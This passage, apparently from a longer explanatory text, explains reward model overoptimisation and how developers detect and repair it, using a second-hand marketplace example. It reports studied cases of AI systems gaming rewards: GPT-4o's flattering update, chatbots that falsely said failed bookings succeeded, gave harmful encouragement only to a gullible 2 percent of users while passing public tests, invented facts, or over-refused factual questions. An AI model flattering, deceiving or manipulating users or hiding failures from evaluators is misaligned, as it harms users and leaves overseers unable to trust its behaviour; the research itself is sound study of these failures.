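Measuring overoptimisation requires scoring a policy on both the proxy and the true objective at many points in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, made this practical in 2022 by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The researchers used the gold model to label which of two texts was better, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

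The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

- d × (a − b × d) when the policy wrote n texts and the proxy chose the best one
- d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The curves peak at d = a/2b and d = exp(a/b − 1) respectively. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000.

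The gold score peaked later and higher with larger proxies, and more data helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping early, although the researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

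Gao and colleagues also explain why noise alone can't produce these curves. If a proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the noise varies as much as the gold score does, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy, so more optimisation would never lower it. They attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to texts unlike those in the reward model's training data.

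The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits direct methods, including DPO, which Alibaba used to train its title writer. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as the gold score.

None of these experiments has current models' scale, but newer work supports the general shape and adds a rule for data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, conclude that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

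√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. With too small a K, the policy can't use everything the data shows. Beyond about ln M, further divergence brings no reliable gain and risks overoptimisation.

The formula comes from a simple model in which each possible output has an independent, normally distributed quality. M comparisons can involve at most 2M outputs, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best of 2M random draws is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average, which grows very slowly with M. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises ln M from 9.2 to 13.8, so 100 times as much data justifies only 50 percent more divergence and increases the gain by about 22 percent.

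The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance when the researchers tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It fitted this well even though independence seems a strange assumption for text, since what a reward model learns from one title for a wool jacket surely applies in part to similar ones.

These studies all measure the prediction gap but leave out the goal gap. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. The "like new" example has no prediction gap because the reward is the true click rate, as if M were infinite, so a rule based on the amount of data would set no limit on training. Yet value peaks at a KL divergence of about 0.005, and the policy that ruins every worn listing has a divergence of only 1.7, about the same as choosing the best of 14 titles. A KL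 budget that would be cautious in Gao's experiments could be far too large for a reward with a goal gap.

### How much of the gain is real?

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured the share of a proxy's gain that true quality doesn't back. Their measure, the *capture index*, is

1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score)

with both scores in standard deviations. An index of 0 means that the whole gain is real. At 1 none of it is, and above 1 quality has fallen. The "like new" policy that puts the phrase on every title has an index of about 2.1.

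The researchers trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each of two reward models, one Qwen and one Llama. The reward models were equally accurate, each choosing the better of two answers about 80 percent of the time. The gold score was the average of the scores from two larger reward models. After 600 steps with a KL penalty, the capture index ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 across the four combinations. In one run it was only 0.07 at step 50, so the gains were mostly real at first but mostly not later in training.

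The gold score levelled off, whereas in the 2022 curves it fell substantially. Its largest drop from its peak was 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty, which the 2022 experiments mostly lacked, and a run with a weaker penalty did show a larger drop than runs with stronger ones. This fits Gao's finding that a penalty acts like early stopping.

An average can stay flat while models' behaviour changes seriously. When asked about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, models trained on the Qwen reward model invented details in 97 to 100 percent of cases, up from 83 and 95 percent before this training. Models trained on the Llama reward model invented details in only 17 and 30 percent of cases, but they had largely stopped answering ordinary factual questions. They left 67 and 98 percent of them unanswered, usually explaining how to look up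 the answer instead.

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details and the Llama model to signs of diligence, and each policy learned to produce what its reward model scored highly. Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion didn't become noticeably more common, although the gold models scored it much lower and it hardly affected the proxies' scores. This fits the covariance argument: if agreeing and disagreeing earn the same reward, training doesn't push the policy towards either.

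A reward model that can't detect whether a table is oak won't by itself train the policy to lie about the wood in titles. It will do so if it also scores "solid oak" higher than "pine", as it probably would if it were trained on clicks.

More data for the reward model reduced the problem. When policies wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one, the average index fell from 0.42 with 5,000 training pairs to 0.17 with 80,000. The policies and reward models in these experiments had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. The gold score is also only a pair of models, although separate AI judges agreed with it on about 86 percent of pairs. (The researchers tested audits as a remedy too.)

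### Errors that do no harm

A reward can mis-score many outputs without making the policy worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on the true reward during training.

A reward model's error in scoring an output is usually harmless if the output still scores below the policy's starting average. Suppose a gibberish title deserves a reward of 0, the reward model gives it 10, and the policy's titles initially average 30. The error is large, but training will still make the gibberish title less likely, unless it resembles good titles so closely that raising their probability also raises that of the gibberish.

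Errors on outputs that the base model hardly ever writes are also benign, at least for a while. The researchers' guarantee requires the output's starting probability to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. That may be why Corbitt's Hacker News titles looked fine for about 1,000 steps. The base model presumably almost never wrote the layoffs headline, so the headline's inflated score made little difference until training had made it more common.

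Some errors in the proxy even help. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, training gives each output a push equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Common outputs of middling quality therefore gain faster than rare, excellent ones.

In this example with made-up numbers, the reward is the true objective, and the base model writes one of three titles for the torn wool jacket. It writes "Flawless wool jacket" (value 0) 50 percent of the time, the dull "Jacket, size M" (value 0.5) 49.9 percent, and the best title, "Wool jacket, size M, torn lining" (value 1), 0.1 percent. The average value is about 0.25. The push on a title is its probability times the difference between its value and the average, which is about 0.499 × 0.25 = 0.125 for the dull title and 0.001 × 0.75 = 0.00075 for the best. The policy soon writes the dull title almost every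 time, and may take very long to switch to the best one. If a reward model wrongly scored the dull title at 0, only the best title would gain probability, and the policy could reach it sooner.

This faulty reward is misspecified by the usual definition because it no longer ranks the dull title above the false one. Yet it may produce better titles in the time available than a perfect reward would. This is consistent with the work of Skalse and colleagues, who ask whether a proxy could ever mislead, whereas Shang and colleagues ask how it affects a particular policy during training.

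Their proofs assume a single input, a simple kind of policy and exact knowledge of the average reward's slope, which real training only estimates from samples. The single-input assumption matters for the marketplace because the same phrase can help some listings and harm others. In the "like new" example, the error is harmful because the base model writes the phrase often enough to matter, on 4 percent of worn items, and the phrase scores above average, with twice the clicks.

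The theory can help developers choose a reward model. They usually compare reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which the better output gets the higher score, which counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues tried versions that give more weight to the mistakes likely to harm a particular policy. Across several datasets and model families, these versions usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than standard ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. A reward model that suits one base model can mislead another, so a developer who changes the base model needs to evaluate the reward model again.

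## How can such failures be detected?

Even an average of the true objective can hide the failure. Half the items in the "like new" marketplace were worn, so overselling them lowered the site's average value from 4.4 to 0. Suppose instead that only 5 percent of the items are worn, nothing else changes, and the developer again trains on clicks until every title contains "like new".

| Per 100 views | Before training | After training |
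|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 7.05 | 8 |
| Value, all items | 6.92 | 7.2 |
| Value, good items | 7.2 | 8 |
| Value, worn items | 1.6 | −8 |

Clicks and average value both rise. If the developer paid inspectors to estimate value before and after training, their averages would show an improvement, even though people who buy worn items are as badly off as in the original example. Each good item gains 0.8 in value and each worn item loses 9.6, so average value rises on any site with more than 12 good items for every worn one, and this site has 19.

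A model can raise the average value and still miss much of the available improvement. A policy that wrote "like new" only on good items would reach an average value of 7.7. The trained model misses almost two thirds of the improvement that policy would bring, and a developer who looks only at averages has no reason to look for it.

### Reading the titles

The cheapest test is to read what the model writes. Corbitt discovered his layoffs headline this way, after a sudden jump in the reward. As a procedure, the test has three steps:

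1. Save a copy of the policy every 50 or 100 training steps, along with its average reward.
2. When the reward rises much faster than it has been rising, take the copies from before and after the jump and have both write titles for the same listings.
3. Read the two sets side by side, with the listings open.

A jump in average reward often means that the policy has learned something that earns reward on nearly every input. A failure that affects only a few items barely moves the average. When 5 percent of items are worn, average clicks rise by 0.95 in total, with 0.76 coming from good items and 0.19 from worn ones. Even if the policy suddenly began overselling every worn item, average clicks would rise by less than 3 percent.

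A developer also needs to read random titles even when nothing seems wrong. If a share p of titles fail, the chance that n random titles include no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer must read 59 titles if 5 percent fail and 598 if 0.5 percent fail.

In the marketplace with few worn items, unlimited training gives every worn item a false title, which makes 5 percent of all titles false. With a KL penalty of β = 4, the policy oversells about 10 percent of worn items, or 0.5 percent of all titles. If the site can identify its worn items, the developer can read 29 of their titles instead of 598 random ones and have the same chance of finding a false title.

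These numbers hold only if the reader checks each title against the item and recognises every failure. A reader who misses half of the false titles needs to check 119 random titles instead of 59.

One false title doesn't show that training did any harm, either, because the base model already oversells 4 percent of worn items. To tell a rate of 4 percent from a rate of 10 percent, the developer would need titles for about 280 worn items from each model. (That gives an 80 percent chance of finding the difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level.)

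### Counting repeated titles and phrases

A program can do some of the reading by measuring what share of the outputs the most common title makes up. That share would be close to 100 percent for Corbitt's policy and close to zero for a healthy one. This wouldn't catch the "like new" policy, whose titles are nearly all different because they name different items, so the program should also count phrases and compare their frequency with past listings. When few items are worn, this comparison would show "like new" rising from 76 percent of titles to 100 percent, but that change isn't obviously bad.

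Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, made this kind of comparison at Google. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on three tasks, and for two of the tasks they compared the outputs with the human preference data used to train the reward models. About 8 percent of the chatbot answers in that data were lists, but the share rose to roughly half after training against each of three of the five reward models. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although the summaries that people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. On the third task, which rewarded factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and mentioned fewer numbers.

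Such counts take almost no compute, so a developer can run them on every saved copy of the policy. But someone has to think of the feature first. The Google team found these habits by manual inspection and then wrote code to measure them. Some repetition is also harmless, since a shoe shop may well want the size in every title. Counting repetition would also miss a policy that invented a different false headline for each post.

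### Scoring by context

The last row of the table at the start of this section shows the failure. To get such a row, the developer groups listings by context, such as condition, category or price, and calculates clicks, value and complaints for each group.

This test depends on the developer choosing the right groups. Suppose the site groups listings by category and 5 percent of the items in every category are worn. Then average value rises for coats, lamps and books, and the developer sees an improvement in each. The site's records may also be wrong, as they would be for a worn jacket that eBay moved into its middle grade by default.

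Testing more groups produces more false alarms. If the developer tests 100 groups at the 5 percent significance level, about five will seem to have changed even if none has. The developer needs to retest any group with an alarming result on a fresh sample before acting on it.

### Swapping the item's condition

A developer can also test whether an item's condition affects the titles the policy generates. This doesn't require clicks, returns or any other data on buyer behavior.

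1. Take a listing for an item in good condition and make a copy in which the item is worn. Change everything that shows its condition, including the description and the photo, and nothing else.
2. Have the policy write 100 titles for each version.
3. Compare how often "like new" appears.

Before training, the phrase appears in 80 percent of titles for the good version and 4 percent for the worn one. After unlimited training, it appears in 100 percent of titles for both. The titles still describe the item's condition, but that condition no longer affects whether the phrase appears.

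The developer should look at both rates, and above all at whether the rate for worn items has gone up, because the gap between the rates can mislead on its own. At β = 4, "like new" appears on 92 percent of good items and 10 percent of worn ones. That gap is wider than before training, which could suggest that the policy has become more discerning, yet the value of worn items has fallen from 1.6 to about 1. A gap of zero doesn't necessarily indicate a failure, since a policy that never writes "like new" also has one.

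The same method works for titles that are true but unsuitable. If we change the product in a listing from a beach towel to a funeral urn, the model should leave jokes and countdowns out of the new title.

A swap test covers only the feature that the developer swaps. A model could describe condition accurately and still call a pine table oak. Careless editing can also make the result misleading. If the description mentions a torn lining but the photo still shows a perfect jacket, the test measures how the model handles contradictions rather than how it describes worn items.

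### Keeping one measure out of training

Another safeguard is to check the titles against a measure left out of the reward, such as returns, complaints, or ratings by experts who compare each title with its item.

Suppose buyers return 2 percent of good items, 4 percent of worn items with honest titles and 40 percent of worn items titled "like new". If 5 percent of items are worn and sales are spread evenly over the listings, training raises the return rate from 2.2 percent to 3.9 percent. Average value rises in the same marketplace because gains on good items outweigh the losses. The return rate nearly doubles because it measures only bad outcomes, so better titles on good items can't offset the increase.

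Returns arrive weeks after the click, however, and some unhappy buyers never send anything back. The developer also has to avoid using returns to choose between models. If the developer trains 50 title-writing models and keeps the one with the fewest returns, returns have become a target too, and the chosen model may be one whose titles appeal to people who rarely return things.

### The update that OpenAI's tests passed

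OpenAI had several measures besides its reward but still released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the review process and what OpenAI missed.

OpenAI tested the new model with questions on maths, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered what a malicious user could do. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users tried it in A/B tests, which recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

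The reward also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the A/B tests measured much the same thing that training had optimized. The same would happen if a title-writing model were trained on clicks and then A/B tested on clicks.

Staff who felt that something was off provided a more independent check. They did not specifically report flattery, though people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, for a while. Some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh good figures against this vague unease. It relied on the figures and later called that the wrong decision.

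Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. A swap test might have caught the problem before the release. For example, a tester could show the model a sound business plan and a hopeless one, and check whether its praise changes. Nobody would run that test without first suspecting flattery, but a complaint that the model feels off is a good reason to look for a specific fault. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process, and says it will block a release over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

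OpenAI also plans to let volunteers try some models early. That will help only if the volunteers report more than whether they like the model. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's community forum, OpenAI partly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A better second measure would be to ask users some weeks later whether the advice had turned out well.

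### A failure aimed at 2 percent of users

GPT-4o's flattery was so widespread that users noticed it within days. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced a failure that would be much harder to find, because their model behaved well with almost everyone.

They took a small Llama chatbot that its makers had already trained to be safe and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. In one setting, users described a problem such as drug use or a temptation to steal, much as they might to a therapist. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to say that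 the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2 percent of the users reward harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded sensible advice. The background information for the 2 percent suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave everybody else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held when the background information did not describe these users as gullible.

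Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed this. Scores often changed little, even for models trained entirely on users who rewarded bad advice. The model trained with 2 percent of such users scored no differently from the original chatbot. When the researchers mixed safety examples into the training, the models did better on these tests but gave nearly as much harmful advice as before.

If every conversation with one of the 2 percent goes wrong, a reader needs to check 149 random conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. The company that runs the chatbot could do this in an afternoon. But the conversations have to come from the users the model was trained on, or users like them. A public test contains few if any of the signs that the model has learned to respond to, so making the test ten times longer might not help. An outside auditor without access to real conversations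 would have difficulty finding this kind of failure.

The researchers also tried using a language model as the reader. It could generally tell harmful from harmless conversations when the harm was blatant, as in the therapy setting. It did much worse with the booking assistant, which sometimes nudged users to reconsider their trip after a failed booking. These messages look reasonable unless the reader knows that the booking failed.

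A swap test exposes the targeting directly. The researchers gave one model two descriptions of the same user that differed only in the user's character, and it responded to one with harmful encouragement and to the other with sound advice, when its answer should have stayed the same. The "like new" failure is the opposite, because the title stays the same when it should change. Before running a swap test, a developer therefore has to decide what a good model would do.

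These experiments used only simulated users, and real buyers have no line of text describing their character. But a marketplace that personalises its titles has each buyer's purchase history. A title-writing model rewarded for sales could learn to oversell worn items only to people who have never returned anything, and the return rate would hardly change.

### Disagreement among reward models

Besides testing the policy, researchers have looked for errors in the reward model, where they might find a problem before the policy learns to exploit it.

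One older method is to train several reward models that differ only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. If the models give a title very different scores, the data doesn't determine how good the title is, and a person should review it.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with language models that were small by 2023 standards. For each of three sizes, they trained five copies of a model from scratch, then fine-tuned each copy five times on each task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. The models in each set of 25 performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest ones for Reddit summaries, for example, averaged 71.4 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8.

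When two reward models with different initial training each picked the best of 16 Reddit summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A developer could therefore score the policy's titles with several reward models throughout training and treat falling agreement as a warning.

Most developers would run this test by fine-tuning one existing language model five times, which takes less compute but makes the test less sensitive. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models made this way share many errors because they share their initial training.

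All the reward models shared some errors, regardless of seed. They all gave high scores to the longer summaries and list-style answers described above, so comparing their scores would not have revealed those tendencies. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that when a policy moves far from the training data, the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

For a model that writes listing titles, comparing predictions from several models trained on click logs can reveal only errors in predicting clicks. Five such models may well give different predictions for "Jacket wool wool sale jacket wow", which resembles nothing in their data. They will all predict many clicks for "Flawless wool jacket", because that title does get many clicks, so the comparison won't reveal that the title is misleading if the jacket has flaws.

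### Searching for a reward model's errors

A developer can search for errors in the reward model instead of waiting for the policy to find them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search.

To find good answers that the reward model scores too low, REFORM uses a language model trained to write good answers. At each step this model proposes several likely next words, and REFORM picks the one that the reward model scores lowest, with an adjustment that keeps the text readable. To find bad answers that score too high, REFORM uses a model trained on reversed preferences, which writes bad answers, and picks the words that the reward model scores highest. A generated answer counts as an error if the reward model ranks it and its competing answer from the original data in the wrong order.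 In the researchers' example, a refusal to explain bomb-making gets a low score once some of its words are in capitals.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random edits and with asking a strong language model to vary a preset list of attributes. All three methods found bad answers that the reward model overrated, but only REFORM was much good at finding good answers that the reward model underrated. A later version of the paper adds that REFORM found a weakness in how Qwen reward models handle multilingual text, which a preset list could easily have left out.

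The researchers then corrected the errors they had found and added them to the training data, about 4,250 new pairs on top of 42,537. The retrained reward model handled padding, repetition and misspellings better on average. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.28 to 62.69 percent, and on a second dataset from 68.75 to 67.01 percent.

Pathmanathan and Huang say that REFORM finds examples of errors without explaining them, and that it can't find them all. For a marketplace, the results depend largely on which titles the developer gives it as "good" and "bad". If the only data is click logs, a bad title is one that people didn't click, so REFORM will find titles that the reward model scores highly but people ignore. It would miss "Flawless wool jacket", because people do click on it. If experts have labelled some titles as honest and others as misleading, REFORM can search for the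 errors the marketplace needs to find, which are misleading titles that the reward model scores highly.

### Conflicts between the reward model and the base model

The base model can help detect these failures because it learned from sellers who mostly avoided overselling. If a title earns a high reward but the base model would rarely generate it, either the reward or the base model may be wrong. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a score.

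For each input, they sample several answers from the base model. They then work out how far each answer's reward is from the average for that input, in standard deviations, and do the same for the logarithm of its probability. The conflict score is the size of the difference between the two:

|standardised reward − standardised log-probability|

A second measure, based on Kendall's tau, compares how the reward model and the base model rank the answers. It counts the pairs of answers that both models put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. A result of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. The method sends answers for human review when an input has low ranking agreement and a high average conflict score.

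This test works rather well on the "like new" example. Suppose the base model writes eight titles for a worn jacket and one includes the phrase. That title is 2.6 standard deviations above average for clicks and 2.6 below average for log-probability, so its conflict score is 5.3. The seven honest titles each score 0.8. For a good item, "like new" is the more likely wording and also gets more clicks, so there is no conflict. The test picks out only the harmful titles, although it uses no information about value. With only eight samples, though, the phrase would appear for just 28 percent of worn items.

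The example suits the method because most sellers are honest. In the market for ungraded baseball cards in 2001, bold claims were common, so a base model trained on those listings would often make them and the reward model would score them highly. Liu and colleagues assume that there is little risk when the two models agree, which depends on having a good base model. A conflict can also mean that training is about to improve something. If the base model almost never mentions a torn lining and the reward model favours titles that do, the conflict score will also be high. Liu and colleagues therefore want a person to review the conflicts instead of simply lowering the reward.

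The researchers tested the method on safety and helpfulness, using a reward model deliberately trained on limited data. For safety, the base model and the reward model had each learned about a different set of harms. The researchers sent either high-conflict answers or the same number of random answers for review, retrained the reward model on the verdicts, and then trained the policy. GPT-4o reviewed the answers in place of people, and a stronger reward model graded the results.

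| Answers sent for review | Safety score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| High conflict | −3.53 | 3.31 |

These figures are for the strictest thresholds reported, at which the fewest answers went for review. Liu and colleagues take the good results at strict thresholds as evidence that the most severe conflicts are the most informative. But the random selection also did better when it contained fewer answers, which conflict can't explain, so the comparison with random answers is the stronger evidence.

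### Working out what the model has learned to pursue

Most of these tests require the developer to guess what might go wrong, then name a phrase to count or a feature to swap. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that aims to avoid this guesswork. It uses copies of the policy saved during training to build a list of objectives in plain English that together account for the reward.

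1. A language model reads the answers that successive copies gave to the same prompts, and suggests what is changing, such as "increase response length".
2. Other language models score the answers on each suggestion. Obj-Disco picks the suggestion that does most to explain the reward, and keeps it if different scorers agree about it and the scores follow a regular trend during training.
3. The next round concentrates on prompts where the list so far explains the reward badly.

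To check the lists, the researchers trained new policies on the discovered objectives alone. These policies earned more than 90 percent of the original policy's reward. This shows that training on a list is enough to reproduce most of the reward, but a different list might work equally well.

The test closest to a real audit used an openly available reward model for helpful conversation. Obj-Disco reported objectives such as giving clearer practical advice, but also reported that training made the policy more willing to discuss illegal or unethical acts. It found an undesirable objective in 58.8 percent of 34 trials. Checking a prepared list of 15 objectives found one in 44.1 percent, and asking a language model to list objectives from a random sample of answers found one in none of the trials.

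A single run missed the problem about 40 percent of the time. If runs are independent, three of them would all miss it about 7 percent of the time, but each run is expensive. Saving copies of the model throughout training seems to help. In a small comparison, the full version of Obj-Disco found the misaligned behaviour in three trials out of four, while a version that was given only the first and last copies found it in one.

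The method uses language models both to suggest objectives and to score them, which Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin acknowledge may introduce biases. It also starts each round from a random pool of prompts, so if the pool is small, it could miss a failure that affects 2 percent of users.

If the developer ran Obj-Disco on the marketplace with few worn items, it might show that titles increasingly describe items as like new. That is an improvement for 95 percent of the listings, but the developer would still have to look at the worn items separately, or swap the condition of a few listings, to find out that worn items are also wrongly described as like new.

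## How can the reward be repaired, and what does each repair leave open?

Once a developer knows that the title writer calls worn items "like new", the most direct repair is to penalize the false claim by more than the reward it gains, as Corbitt did with his grounding check. In the "like new" marketplace, we can work out how large the penalty has to be and how a policy could evade it.

### Charging for unsupported claims

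Suppose a second language model reads each title alongside the listing's description, photos and condition. It flags 80 percent of the false "like new" titles and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the true ones. Each flag subtracts P clicks per 100 views from the title's reward. "Like new" adds 4 clicks per 100 views, so training removes the phrase wherever the average penalty is greater than 4.

- For worn items, the average loss is 0.8 × P, which exceeds 4 when P is above 5.
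- For good items, the average loss is 0.1 × P, which exceeds 4 when P is above 40.

Any penalty between 5 and 40 therefore stops the false claims and keeps the true ones. Unlimited training then produces the best policy in the example, with a value of 5 instead of 0. The range is wide, so the developer needs only a rough estimate of how many clicks the phrase earns.

Suppose that "hardly used" attracts as many clicks as "like new" and misleads buyers just as badly, but the check flags it only 5 percent of the time. With a penalty of 20, a worn item's title earns 4 if it is honest, −8 on average with "like new", and 7 with "hardly used". Training therefore puts "hardly used" in every worn item's title, and value falls back to 0. Only a penalty above 80 would prevent this. At that level, a true "like new" loses at least 8 clicks on average, twice what it earns, so training removes the phrase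 from good items' titles too.

The check's accuracy on old titles is weak evidence of its accuracy after training, because training favours whatever wording the check misses. The developer has to measure the accuracy again on titles the trained policy generates.

A KL penalty helps with this problem because it slows the spread of the rare false phrase after the check removes the common one. If the base model writes "hardly used" in only one title in 1,000, then with β = 1 and a check penalty of 20, the trained policy oversells about 2 percent of worn items, and value is about 4.8. Without the check, at the same β, it oversells 69 percent of them, and value is 1.5.

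Corbitt's version gave any title that failed the check a score of zero. That would also work for "like new", since a false title would earn 1.6 on average and an honest one 4. But the check has to be more accurate when a false title earns more. If honest titles earn 3 points and false ones earn 180, roughly the jump that Corbitt described, false titles still earn more on average unless the check catches more than 98 percent of them. Mild exaggerations are harder to catch than an obvious falsehood, such as a headline about layoffs at Google on an unrelated post, but they probably earn less.

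A grounding check would also pass "Last One Left! Oak Urn, Go Out in Style", because every word is true. Another repair is to use different rewards in different contexts, as Kim and Seo (2024) did with a chatbot in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*. For open-ended questions, their reward favoured long answers that stayed on the subject and didn't repeat themselves. For questions with a definite answer, it dropped the bonus for length and favoured answers close to a reference answer. Of the four rewards they compared, this one tracked the scores of a much larger reward model most closely during training.

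A marketplace could likewise reward jokes in titles for party supplies and penalise them for funeral goods, but only if someone anticipates that funeral goods need a different rule. Sorting the inputs also introduces errors. Kim and Seo used GPT-4 to sort their questions, and when they checked 100 of its decisions, they agreed with about 83 percent.

### Rewarding purchases that buyers keep

A developer can replace clicks with an outcome closer to the true objective, instead of penalising particular faults. In the wool jacket example, a reward that counts purchases that buyers keep would favour the honest title over "Flawless wool jacket" by three to one.

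Purchases kept are a noisier signal than clicks. The marketplace would have to show each title about 1,500 times to be reasonably sure which gets more clicks, and about 7,800 times to be equally sure which leads to more purchases kept. (Both figures give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.) Because a second-hand jacket can be sold only once, the marketplace would also have to combine results from many similar jackets, and it would have to wait until the return period had ended.

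A marketplace can look further ahead, at whether its buyers come back. Coles, Jaffe and colleagues measured this with Airbnb's records in *Quality Externalities on Platforms*. For each stay before 2018, they counted the guest's later trips and subtracted the number expected from the guest's age, gender and travel history, the location, and the details of the stay. A listing's *guest return propensity* is the average of these differences over its stays.

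The researchers tested whether better listings cause guests to return by comparing people who had searched for the same place and dates, about equally far in advance, but had seen different listings. Booking a listing with a propensity one standard deviation higher led a guest to take 0.60 more trips later, an increase of 29 percent. That was more than twice the effect of a similar difference in star ratings.

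Other measures barely capture a listing's propensity to make guests want to use Airbnb again. Its correlation with the listing's rating was 0.04. When the listings in search results had a propensity one standard deviation higher, immediate bookings rose by about 1 percent. Guests apparently couldn't tell which places would make them want to return to Airbnb, so a title writer trained on clicks or bookings would earn little reward for steering people to those places.

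Return visits are a difficult reward to train on, however:

- They are slow. Only about a third of first-time guests took another trip within 400 days.
- They are noisy. After a booked stay, guests took 2.3 more trips on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2. Detecting an effect of 0.1 trips from a new style of title would take about 42,000 bookings with each style.
- They are sparse. Half of all listings had hosted six trips or fewer. To avoid mistaking luck for quality, the researchers moved each listing's figure towards the average for similar listings, which helped to reduce the spread between listings from 1.71 trips to 0.66.

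Return visits can also mislead. More than 95 percent of guests with at least 25 trips returned within 400 days, whatever their last stay was like. A title writer rewarded for raw return visits could learn to write "Ideal for business travellers" on every listing, because that title attracts people who were coming back anyway. Coles and colleagues avoid this by adjusting for past trips, the most important guest characteristic they found. But their measure describes homes, which a title can't improve. To reward titles for return visits, Airbnb would have to assign titles at random and wait to see whether guests returned.

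### Asking for ratings after the consequences

A developer who can simulate what happens after the purchase may avoid some of this waiting. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from simulated customers who had already learned how their purchases turned out.

The chatbot in their marketplace can see the features of three products, but the customer can't. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, has to ask. The customer then buys one of the products or nothing, and rates the chatbot. The researchers scored the true result as 0 for no purchase and −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

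When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction but pushed the true result below zero. In one example, the chatbot told the customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers gave their ratings after learning whether the product met their requirement, training raised both satisfaction and the true result. Asked the same question, this second chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K.

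Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with the two kinds of chatbot in ten scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

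Someone who saw only the first row would have preferred the worse chatbot, if either.

The simulated outcomes come from a language model, which can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors matter less than a customer's, because the chatbot's claims are not an input to the simulation. A false claim that a television has 8K resolution can therefore change what a customer expects without affecting the simulated television's resolution.

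The same idea could work for listing titles. A simulated buyer would read the title, decide whether to buy, see the item's true condition and then give a rating. The marketplace would get thousands of ratings in a day without waiting for returns. But the simulation can only reveal defects that are in the marketplace's data. If the torn lining isn't recorded there, the simulated buyer would still rate the "flawless" jacket highly. The ratings would also be predictions of how buyers react, so they would bring back the prediction gap that real returns avoid.

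Ratings of this kind may also be too lenient on excessive caution. In the human study, people who didn't buy learned nothing more after their decision, so someone the chatbot had discouraged from buying a suitable television would never have found out. The researchers warn that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages.

### Constraints in place of a weighted sum

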